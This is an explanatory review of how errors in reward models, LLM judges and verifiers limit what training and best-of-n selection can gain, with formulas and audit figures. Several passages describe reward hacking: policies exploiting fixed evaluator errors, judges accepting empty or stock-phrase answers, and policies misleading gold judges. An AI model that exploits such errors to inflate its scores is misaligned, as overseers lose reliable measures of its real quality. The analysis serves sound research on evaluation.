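# The limits of training language models against imperfect automated evaluators

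## Automated evaluators and the errors they make

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it further to produce the outputs they want, such as a correct solution or a program that runs. This second stage needs a score for every output the model tries, often millions of them. People are too slow and expensive to provide that many, so another program does most of the scoring. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model being trained is called the policy, and the program that scores its outputs is called the evaluator.

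Automated evaluators make mistakes, and a model trained on their scores learns from those mistakes too, so its score can rise even when the model has not improved.

### Where the scores come from

One common evaluator is the reward model. People look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and developers fit a model that gives each output a number, so that the numbers predict the picks. The usual link between numbers and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking by paired comparison:

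$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the reward model's scores. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means that A is picked about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Fitting adjusts $r$ to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters, so the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Fitting also raises the scores of answers with any feature that predicts the picks. If annotators tend to choose the longer answer, longer answers will score higher whether or not the length makes them better.

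An LLM judge needs no comparison data. Developers instruct a language model to grade an output or choose between two, sometimes giving it a reference answer or a list of criteria (a rubric).

A verifier either accepts or rejects an output. For mathematics, it is typically a rule-based program that extracts the final answer, normalises the notation and compares the result with a reference answer. For code, it is a test suite that runs the submitted program. Training on such verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making this method popular. A verifier can also be an LLM judge that compares an output with the reference answer and gives a yes-or-no verdict.

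### How scores change a model

The simplest way to use an evaluator's scores is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy. The policy generates n outputs for a prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning alters the policy itself, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt, the evaluator gives each a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm works out how far each stands above or below its group:

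$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

The $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a verifier accepts two outputs out of eight, each accepted output gets about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58, and the update makes the accepted outputs more probable and the rejected ones less probable. If all eight verdicts are the same, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The calculation doesn't account for whether the verdicts are correct, so, as Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

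Scores can also guide development outside a training run. In a keep-if-better loop, a developer or an automated system changes something (the prompt, the training data, a setting), has the evaluator score the old and new versions on the same tasks, and keeps the new version if its average is higher. The next round starts from the version that was kept.

All of this moves the outputs away from where they started, and researchers want a measure of how far. The common choice is KL divergence:

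$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs $y$ written by the trained policy $\pi$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become since training began. It is zero for an unchanged policy. For best-of-n, the standard formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, so the last sixtyfold increase adds only about four units. Many training recipes subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, to keep the policy near its starting point.

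KL divergence is a decent measure of how much a policy has been optimized within one method, but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same effect. They also note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the score, which raises the KL divergence without changing anything else of interest.

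### Three parts of a score

Write the score that an evaluator gives to output $y$ on one occasion as

$$s(y) = q(y) + b(y) + e$$

The proxy score for an output $y$ is the sum $q(y) + b(y) + e$, and training uses only this total. Here $q(y)$ is true quality, meaning whatever the designers wanted to measure. The fixed error, $b(y)$, is the same each time the evaluator scores that output. The fresh noise, $e$, changes with each query and averages zero. An LLM judge usually has fresh noise because it samples its output, so the same essay may get a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next. A rule-based checker normally has no fresh noise, so all its errors are fixed.

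Averaging repeated scores reduces only the fresh noise $e$. If $e$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the average of $k$ independent readings has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. The fixed error is the same in every reading, so it remains in the average.

Suppose output A is truly better than output B by 0.2, but the judge's fixed error favours B by 0.5, perhaps because B is more fluent. Each reading also adds fresh noise with standard deviation 1. On average, the judge then scores B higher by 0.3. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single reading of each output puts B ahead about 58% of the time, so the judge does slightly worse than a coin toss. Averaging 16 readings of each output cuts the noise in each average to 0.25, and B wins about 80% of the time. With 100 readings, B wins about 98% of the time. The extra readings give a steadier estimate of $q + b$, not of the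 true quality $q$. Without the fixed error, averaging 16 readings would put A ahead about 71% of the time.

An output that scores highest among many probably ranks first partly because of error in its favour. Gao and colleagues give the simplest model of this, in which the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. The real share of each extra point of proxy score is then the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of an apparent gain is real.

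An evaluator can make the same error every time it scores a particular output without its errors following any pattern across outputs. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, built an artificial case in which a hash of the data source, the reference answer and the output text decided whether to flip the verdict. The same output always drew the same verdict, but the flips were scattered over different outputs. The checker rejected 5% of correct answers in safe formats and 45% in risky ones. Within a format, such errors average out over many different outputs, though rescoring one output will not remove them. The difference in error rates between formats does not average out. A fixed error is exploitable if it favours the policy and the policy can learn to trigger it, and in that case the type of error matters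 more for training than its rate.

### Error rates for verdicts

Yes-or-no verdicts allow a simpler account. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right outputs that it rejects. With $r^* = 1$ for a right output and $r^* = 0$ for a wrong one, Cai and colleagues show that the average reward $\tilde{r}$ is

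$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\, r^*$$

The term in brackets is Youden's index, J, the gap between the average reward of a right output and that of a wrong one. J is 1 for a flawless verifier. At J = 0, right and wrong outputs receive the same average reward, so the verdicts carry no information, and below zero wrong outputs receive more. A verifier that rejects 14% of right outputs and accepts no wrong ones has J = 0.86, and so does one that accepts 14% of wrong outputs and rejects no right ones.

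The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is right. In practice, errors also depend on wording and format, so Cai and colleagues treat the two rates as effective averages.

### What audits have found

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 answers from several models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each as right or wrong. They ran three popular checkers on the answers from one strong open model. Answers that passed were right more than 99% of the time, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected 22% on Skywork-OR1, a harder set of problems, and more than 40% on general science questions. The rules can fail to match equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" when the reference is "180 minutes". The checkers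 rejected correct answers from stronger models more often, because those models solve harder problems whose answers come in forms the rules do not cover.

The meaning of a published percentage depends on its denominator. *TinyV* (2025), which introduces a small language model for catching wrongly rejected answers, reports that 38.5% of the answers one checker rejected were correct. This is different from the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that a checker rejects. If 920 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker rejects all 80 wrong answers and 50 correct ones, then 38.5% of the answers it rejects are correct, but its false negative rate is 5.4%.

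Automated checkers often reject correct answers because of trivial formatting. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and tested four checker configurations on them. The most tolerant accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the cases. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures. Models do not produce these rewrites at the rates Xin tested, so the results show how brittle the checkers are but do not measure their error rates in training.

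The same audit found a clear example of fixed error in the other direction. One checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or above, so 10,001 passed for 10,000. Overall, it accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers. This rule can't be inferred from that rate alone, and running the checker again would produce the same errors.

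When LLM judges err, they usually accept a wrong answer rather than reject a correct one. On 500 competition-style problems, Cai and colleagues counted 52 correct answers that a rule checker rejected and no wrong ones that it accepted. An LLM verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a response that ended in a string of empty answer boxes. Gupta and Joshi restate the LLM verifier's counts as 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, but these are shares of all 500 outputs, not of the wrong and correct outputs separately. If half of the outputs were correct, the verifier's false positive rate would be 67% and its false negative rate 32%, so J would be about zero.

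Some judges accept outputs that contain no answer. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which judges were given only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these outputs and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, while GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 only 6.0%. All four models date from 2024. Gupta and Joshi add that larger judges are not reliably safer.

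There are exceptions to both tendencies. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one calibration test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.59. Test suites follow fixed rules but often accept wrong programs, because they check only the cases that somebody thought of. In one audit in the survey, an attacking program found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Of the tests that language models wrote, 61.9% had the opposite defect and rejected the reference repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to. That seems right, though for mathematics it is still a fair first guess that rules will err by rejecting correct answers and judges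 by accepting wrong ones.

Nearly all of these figures describe a fixed set of outputs. A policy's outputs change as it trains, and the error rates may change with them. The survey cites a verifier that works without a reference answer and accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models but 83% from strong ones. This comparison took place outside training, so it is a reason for caution about static audits, but it doesn't measure how error rates change during a run.

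### The gold-evaluator design

An audit measures how often an evaluator errs, but not how training on that evaluator affects a policy. Measuring that effect requires tracking the policy's true quality throughout the run, and if a cheap and accurate measure of true quality existed, developers would train on it instead. Most controlled studies therefore use a stand-in for true quality, called a gold evaluator.

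Gao and colleagues introduced the design. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and they used the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and had the gold model score the results as optimisation proceeded. The policy never trained on the gold scores. Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy score rises while the gold score falls.

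Studies of verifiers use the same idea with different components. Huang and colleagues trained policies on a verifier's verdicts and also had GPT-4o score the outputs as an "oracle". In their main experiments, Cai and colleagues instead took a set of verdicts they treated as clean and deliberately corrupted it, accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of right ones, so that they knew the error rates.

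The weakness is that a gold evaluator has a $b(y)$ of its own. Subtracting the gold score from the proxy score cancels any fixed error that the two share, so the experiment measures only the errors on which they differ. Gao and colleagues' proxies had the same architecture as their gold model and were trained on its labels, so whatever the gold model wrongly rewarded counted as quality. This does no harm when measuring how far a proxy strays from its target, but it matters a good deal when judging whether people would find the policy's outputs better.

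A policy's outputs can also mislead the gold evaluator. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, policies trained against judges that reason before they grade produced outputs that misled the gold judge as well. These policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that also relies on an LLM judge. Checking the gold evaluator against people beforehand is at best a partial safeguard. GPT-4o agreed closely with human labels in Huang and colleagues' check (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the check covered ordinary answers, and a policy trained for hundreds of steps against a flawed verifier may no longer write them.

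Even so, researchers can use the design to study questions that an audit cannot settle. When a policy trains on an imperfect evaluator's scores, or a developer uses them for selection, do the evaluator's errors stop improvement at some point, only slow it down, or turn it into decline? If there is a limit, can anything move it?

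## The case that evaluator error caps what training can gain

Some researchers hold that evaluator error limits how much a model can improve. Training and selection favour whatever the evaluator scores highly, so once its ranking of outputs stops matching their true quality, more optimisation has no correct signal to follow. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) state this view most bluntly in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. They argue that every self-improvement loop relies on some signal in place of human judgement, and that "the loop's ceiling is exactly the quality of that substitute".

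As evidence, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators. Proof checkers come first because they never accept a false proof, followed by tests that run code, then reward models and LLM judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. Across the papers, systems improved most when their evaluators ranked near the top. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that have discovered new algorithms, score every candidate program automatically. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". Another possible explanation is that tasks with good checkers, such as mathematics and programming, are easier to improve at for other reasons.

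Evaluator errors clearly hinder training. Whether they also cap what training can gain depends on how the errors are distributed, and in the simplest case they don't.

### Independent, normal errors

Suppose an evaluator's score is an output's true quality plus an error independent of quality, and that quality and error are both normally distributed with equal variance. Their variances add, so the score's standard deviation is 1.41 times that of quality. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-scoring of 16 outputs raises the score by 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 standard deviations of quality. Because the variances are equal, on average half of that increase is quality and half is error. True quality therefore rises by 1.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 under a perfect evaluator.

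For any number of samples, the true gain is

$$m_n \, \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_{\text{err}}^2}}$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_{\text{err}}$ are the standard deviations of quality and error, and $m_n$ is the average height of the best of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 3.2 for 1,000 draws and 4.3 for 60,000, and it keeps growing, roughly like $\sqrt{2 \log n}$. The true gain grows in step, to 2.3 and then 3.0. A larger error variance makes the fraction smaller but never zero. The error therefore costs samples (this evaluator needs about 100 to match what a perfect one gets from 16), and if progress stops, that is because the policy has no better outputs to offer.

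Gao and colleagues point out that if independent normal noise were the only problem, true quality would rise whenever the proxy score did. In their experiments, it eventually fell even as the proxy score kept rising. A ceiling requires errors that are occasionally enormous, errors that vary with quality, or too little data to tell good outputs from bad.

### Rare, enormous errors

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved an extreme version of this for heavy-tailed errors. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential:

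$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Extreme errors are far more likely under a heavy-tailed distribution than under a bell curve. When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score while its KL divergence from the starting point is arbitrarily small. Moving a little extra probability onto the outputs with the largest errors produces such a policy.

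For example, if the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, the starting policy produces an error above one million once in a trillion outputs. Shifting the policy so that this happens once in 100,000 outputs raises the average error by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a shift with the same KL divergence could raise their average by at most 0.017. True quality barely changes, because 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are the same as before.

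Training may not find such policies even though they exist. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could leave room for real improvement. They also proved a result about selection that does not depend on how training behaves. Suppose a developer discards all outputs that score below a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is heavy enough, the average true quality of the remaining outputs falls back to where it started. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average true quality grows without limit. This is because a very high score most likely comes from good quality plus some luck when errors follow a bell curve, but from a single enormous mistake when errors are heavy-tailed.

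Kwa and colleagues looked for this pattern in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written token sequences. In most of the tests the scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but one test was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would have needed a KL divergence of 13 to raise its average reward by a few hundredths of a point. Neither model showed the catastrophic pattern, but light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, and both models are now old and small.

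The theorem doesn't apply when scores are bounded, but evaluator error can still sharply reduce the gain. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and one output in 10,000, at random, triggers a bug that adds 20 standard deviations to its score. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs improves quality by about 2.9 standard deviations on average, because usually none of them triggers the bug. With 30,000 outputs, at least one usually does, and the average gain drops to about 0.9. Getting back to 2.9 takes more than three million outputs, enough to include several hundred buggy ones from which to pick a good one. The gain has no strict ceiling in this example, but few developers would draw enough samples to see it recover.

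### Errors that vary with quality

If errors and quality are correlated but still jointly normal, the real share of each extra point of proxy score is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \text{Cov}(q, \text{err})}{\text{Var}(s)}$$

A negative correlation means the evaluator underrates good outputs and overrates bad ones. If the error varies twice as widely as quality and the correlation is −0.5, the numerator is zero, and best-of-n gains nothing however large $n$ is. With a stronger negative correlation, selection lowers quality from $n = 2$ onward. Because the share is the same at every score, this model cannot produce a gain that rises and then falls. That pattern requires the relation between score and quality to change as the score increases.

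Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. In a reward model's training data, longer answers may always be better, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, and at some point the extra length stops helping but the score keeps rising.

They measured the effect in 2022 with the gold-evaluator design, using GPT-3-series models and, for reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

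$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-n and the second is for reinforcement learning, and each has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a gain of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

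With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the first curve peaks at a gain of 0.6 when $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4, or roughly best-of-150. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak to 1.2 but moves it to a KL divergence of 16, or about best-of-24-million. A small reduction in $\beta$ is therefore valuable if the developer can do the extra optimisation.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at the starting point, so it cannot be right there, but they kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed another free parameter.

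Larger reward models raised the peak score. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, both coefficients for best-of-n changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of reward model size, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ could be held constant across sizes, and only $\beta$ fell. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance, and the coefficients followed no clear pattern as the data grew. A 6-billion-parameter policy, which started from a higher score, gained less than the smaller one and peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

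Gold scores are more erratic for a single prompt than on average. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 against a 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which the reward model scored far higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

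Gao and colleagues attribute part of $\alpha$ to ordinary noise, which reduces the gain, and most of $\beta$ to the reward model's failure on unfamiliar outputs, which reverses the gain. This explanation fits the mathematics above, but they did not test it separately. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

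### Limited preference data

A reward model can only be as good as the comparisons behind it allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, turned this into a bound. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing their rewards, and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most $K$. The average gain in true reward is then at most

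$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain, and the smaller one applies. The first comes from the KL divergence: for any $t > 0$, a standard inequality limits the gain to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and the best choice of $t$ makes this $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about any other response, so picking one that wasn't compared gains nothing on average. About $2pM$ of the compared responses suit a given prompt. Even a developer who knew those responses' rewards exactly could do no better than pick the one with the highest reward, and the highest of $2pM$ draws from a bell curve averages no more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean.

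Let $p = 0.01$ and $M = 300{,}000$, with $K$ as large as the developer likes. Then $2pM = 6{,}000$ and the bound is $4.17\sigma$. Doubling the number of comparisons raises it by about 4%, to $4.33\sigma$. Doubling the bound would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. The bound has no final ceiling, because the logarithm never stops growing, but this hardly matters for any dataset a developer could collect.

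The bound implies that true quality levels off during training, not that it falls. Aouad and colleagues show that if the proxy is the best possible estimate of reward given the data, its average score for any policy equals that policy's average true reward. Optimising harder against such a proxy therefore cannot lower average true reward. A fall in true quality, like the one Gao and colleagues measured, means that the reward model is worse than the best estimate its data allow.

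Aouad and colleagues then tested how the best achievable gain grows with data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold evaluator and labelled up to 300,000 comparisons between responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on $M$ of these comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation ($R^2$) across the ten proxies of each size. For the smallest proxies, a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80% and a straight line in $M$ 57%.

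The finding that the gain grows very slowly with data seems solid, but the exact form of that growth is less certain. For the 0.6B proxies, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ (99.0% against 99.2%), and the two are hard to tell apart over this range. For the 1.7B and 4B proxies, the square root fitted better when the labels had no noise. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random, in proportion to the gold model's confidence, a third of the labels changed and the fits dropped to about 95% or 96%. They selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed policy rather than training one.

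The experiment also does not match the proof, which assumes that the developer learns from a comparison only about the responses in it. Every test response in the experiment answered a new prompt, so none had appeared in a comparison, and by the proof's logic the gain should have been zero. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, and they start from a language model that has already learned a good deal about what makes an answer good. The parameter $p$ loosely represents the generalisation between responses, but nobody has measured it. The experiment supports the slow growth but gives no reason to trust the specific figure of $4.17\sigma$.

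### Whether the gain follows the square root of the divergence

The $\sqrt{K}$ in this bound looks like the target of another paper. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, claim to disprove the belief that the reward gain scales with the square root of the KL divergence. They study the policy that maximises average reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. That policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales, so that

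$$\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\lambda} - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the rescaling constant. Average both sides over the new policy's outputs, do the same for the old policy's, and subtract. The constant cancels, leaving

$$\text{gain} = \lambda \left[ D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) + D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{init}} \,\|\, \pi) \right]$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. This is exact for any reward distribution, and no square root appears in it.

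But $\lambda$ is not constant here, because a developer has to lower it to allow more divergence. If rewards follow a bell curve, multiplying by $e^{r/\lambda}$ shifts the curve up by $\sigma^2/\lambda$ without changing its width. Each of the two divergences is then $K = \sigma^2/2\lambda^2$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which equals Aouad and colleagues' bound. For other distributions, the gain and the bound differ. Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a policy is right 20% of the time. The gain cannot exceed 0.8. It reaches this limit at a KL divergence of $\log 5$, or about 1.6, and more divergence cannot increase it. The square-root bound at that point is 0.9, which is too high but still a valid upper limit.

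The results are consistent. As Monteiro Paes and colleagues note, the square root is exact for bell-curve rewards and an upper bound for a wide class of others. They refute only the idea that it is exact for all rewards. Their formula also concerns the reward that the policy trains on, so by itself it doesn't limit true quality.

For true quality they have a separate result. An output that the proxy overrates by an amount $N$ gets an extra factor of $e^{N/\lambda}$ in its probability, before rescaling. With an error of 1, that factor is 7 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 22,000 when $\lambda = 0.1$. This is why a weak penalty makes small errors matter so much. (They also prove that averaging many reward models removes the damage if the models' errors cancel, a condition that matters for ensembles.)

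### Resampling with an imperfect verifier

Simple arithmetic shows the cap for a yes-or-no verifier. Suppose that 20% of a policy's outputs are correct and that the verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones. Of 100 outputs, it accepts 19 correct ones and 8 incorrect ones. If the developer draws outputs until one passes, that output has a 19 in 27 chance of being correct, or about 70%. Allowing more draws raises the chance that one passes (to 96% with ten draws), but the accepted output is still correct only 70% of the time.

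In general the accuracy is

$$\frac{\pi (1 - \text{FNR})}{\pi (1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - \pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are right to begin with. Here the two kinds of error are far from equal. A verifier that accepted every right output would raise the figure from 70% to only 71%, whereas halving the false positive rate to 5% would raise it to 83%. Youden's index J therefore does not settle the matter. Swap the error rates, so that the verifier accepts 90% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones, and J is still 0.85, but the accuracy becomes 82%.

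Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this cap in practice. They used the tests from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as verifiers, and much larger sets of hidden tests to check whether programs were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the benchmark tests but failed the hidden ones. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their programs that passed the benchmark tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first try.

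Accuracy among accepted answers can also fall as attempts increase, even if each draw is independent, when some tasks are easy and others hard. Suppose the policy is right 80% of the time on half the tasks and 2% of the time on the rest, with the verifier from the first example. After one attempt at each task, 87% of accepted answers are right, because most come from easy tasks. With unlimited attempts, every task yields an accepted answer, including the hard ones, where only 16% are right, so overall accuracy drops to 57%. The developer solves more tasks but also accepts many more wrong answers.

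Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and subtracted a penalty, which they varied, for an incorrect one that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a low penalty, it was much higher for some models.

If a verifier gives a numerical score, the developer can try to get past this limit by requiring a higher score for acceptance. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of right outputs accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted at every threshold. The accuracy of accepted outputs depends on the ratio of these shares, which is 9.5 in the first example. As the threshold rises, both shares shrink towards zero, and their ratio approaches the slope of the curve at its lower left corner.

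The steepness of that corner depends on the tail of the errors. Suppose that right outputs score two points higher than wrong ones on average, with the same kind of noise in both. If the noise follows a bell curve, the slope has no limit, so a strict enough threshold can bring accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%. If the noise has an exponential tail with a scale of one point, the slope stops at $e^2$, or 7.4, and a policy that starts at 20% can reach only 65%. If the noise is heavy-tailed, the slope falls to 1, and the accepted outputs are then no better than a random draw. Kwa and colleagues found the same division for reward models.

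### Stopping early and limiting divergence

If true quality peaks and then falls, developers can try to stop at the peak, either by ending training early or by fixing a KL budget, meaning a maximum KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score there, so its effect on true quality was the same as stopping earlier. They suspect that this result depends on the training settings.

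The peak is hard to find because the proxy score keeps rising past it, so the developer needs some other measurement. Aouad and colleagues' analysis suggests letting the budget grow like $\log(pM)$, so each doubling of the data justifies only 0.7 more units of KL divergence. The analysis gives much less guidance on where to start. With $p = 0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, their upper bound on the gain stops rising at a divergence of 8.7, but the gain they can guarantee stops rising at a divergence of 2.0. For best-of-n, these divergences correspond to about 16,000 samples and about 20 samples. A budget found for best-of-n also won't carry over to reinforcement learning. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods on summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it.

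Limiting a policy's KL divergence from the starting policy gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors, because harmful policies lie very close to the starting one. Kwa and colleagues expect that a policy held to a fixed divergence would use it to trigger ever larger errors, while quality would end up near its original level. The limit also restricts how much training can improve quality. If quality under the starting policy is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy within a divergence of $K$ cannot raise average quality by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with a perfect evaluator.

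Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the true gain before any optimisation. They need a few hundred outputs with a proxy score and at least two human ratings each. For a small KL divergence $K$, they show that the gain in human rating is approximately

$$A\sqrt{K} + BK, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\text{Cov}(J, r)}{\sigma_r}$$

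where $J$ is the human rating, $r$ is the proxy score and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. $A$ is large when people rate high-scoring outputs highly. $B$ depends on how ratings behave at the extremes of the proxy score, and a negative $B$ means that the gain is starting to level off. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, this has the same form as Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n. It also shows why square roots keep turning up, since near the starting point the gain follows one for almost any proxy.

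The forecasts were good for very gentle optimisation. At a KL divergence of 0.10, reweighting a set of human-rated summaries towards higher-scoring ones raised the average rating by 0.215, and the forecast missed by 0.017 on average. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gain was 0.068 and the average miss 0.012. But Choi and colleagues tested most of their forecasts only up to a divergence of 0.10, and these two forecasts only up to 0.20. Even best-of-2 normally reaches 0.19, and the peaks that developers want to find occur at much higher divergences.

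Actual training was harder to predict. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO (direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model) and used a second reward model in place of people. The gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have given at the same divergence. The forecast missed by 0.017, hardly better than the 0.021 error from predicting no gain.

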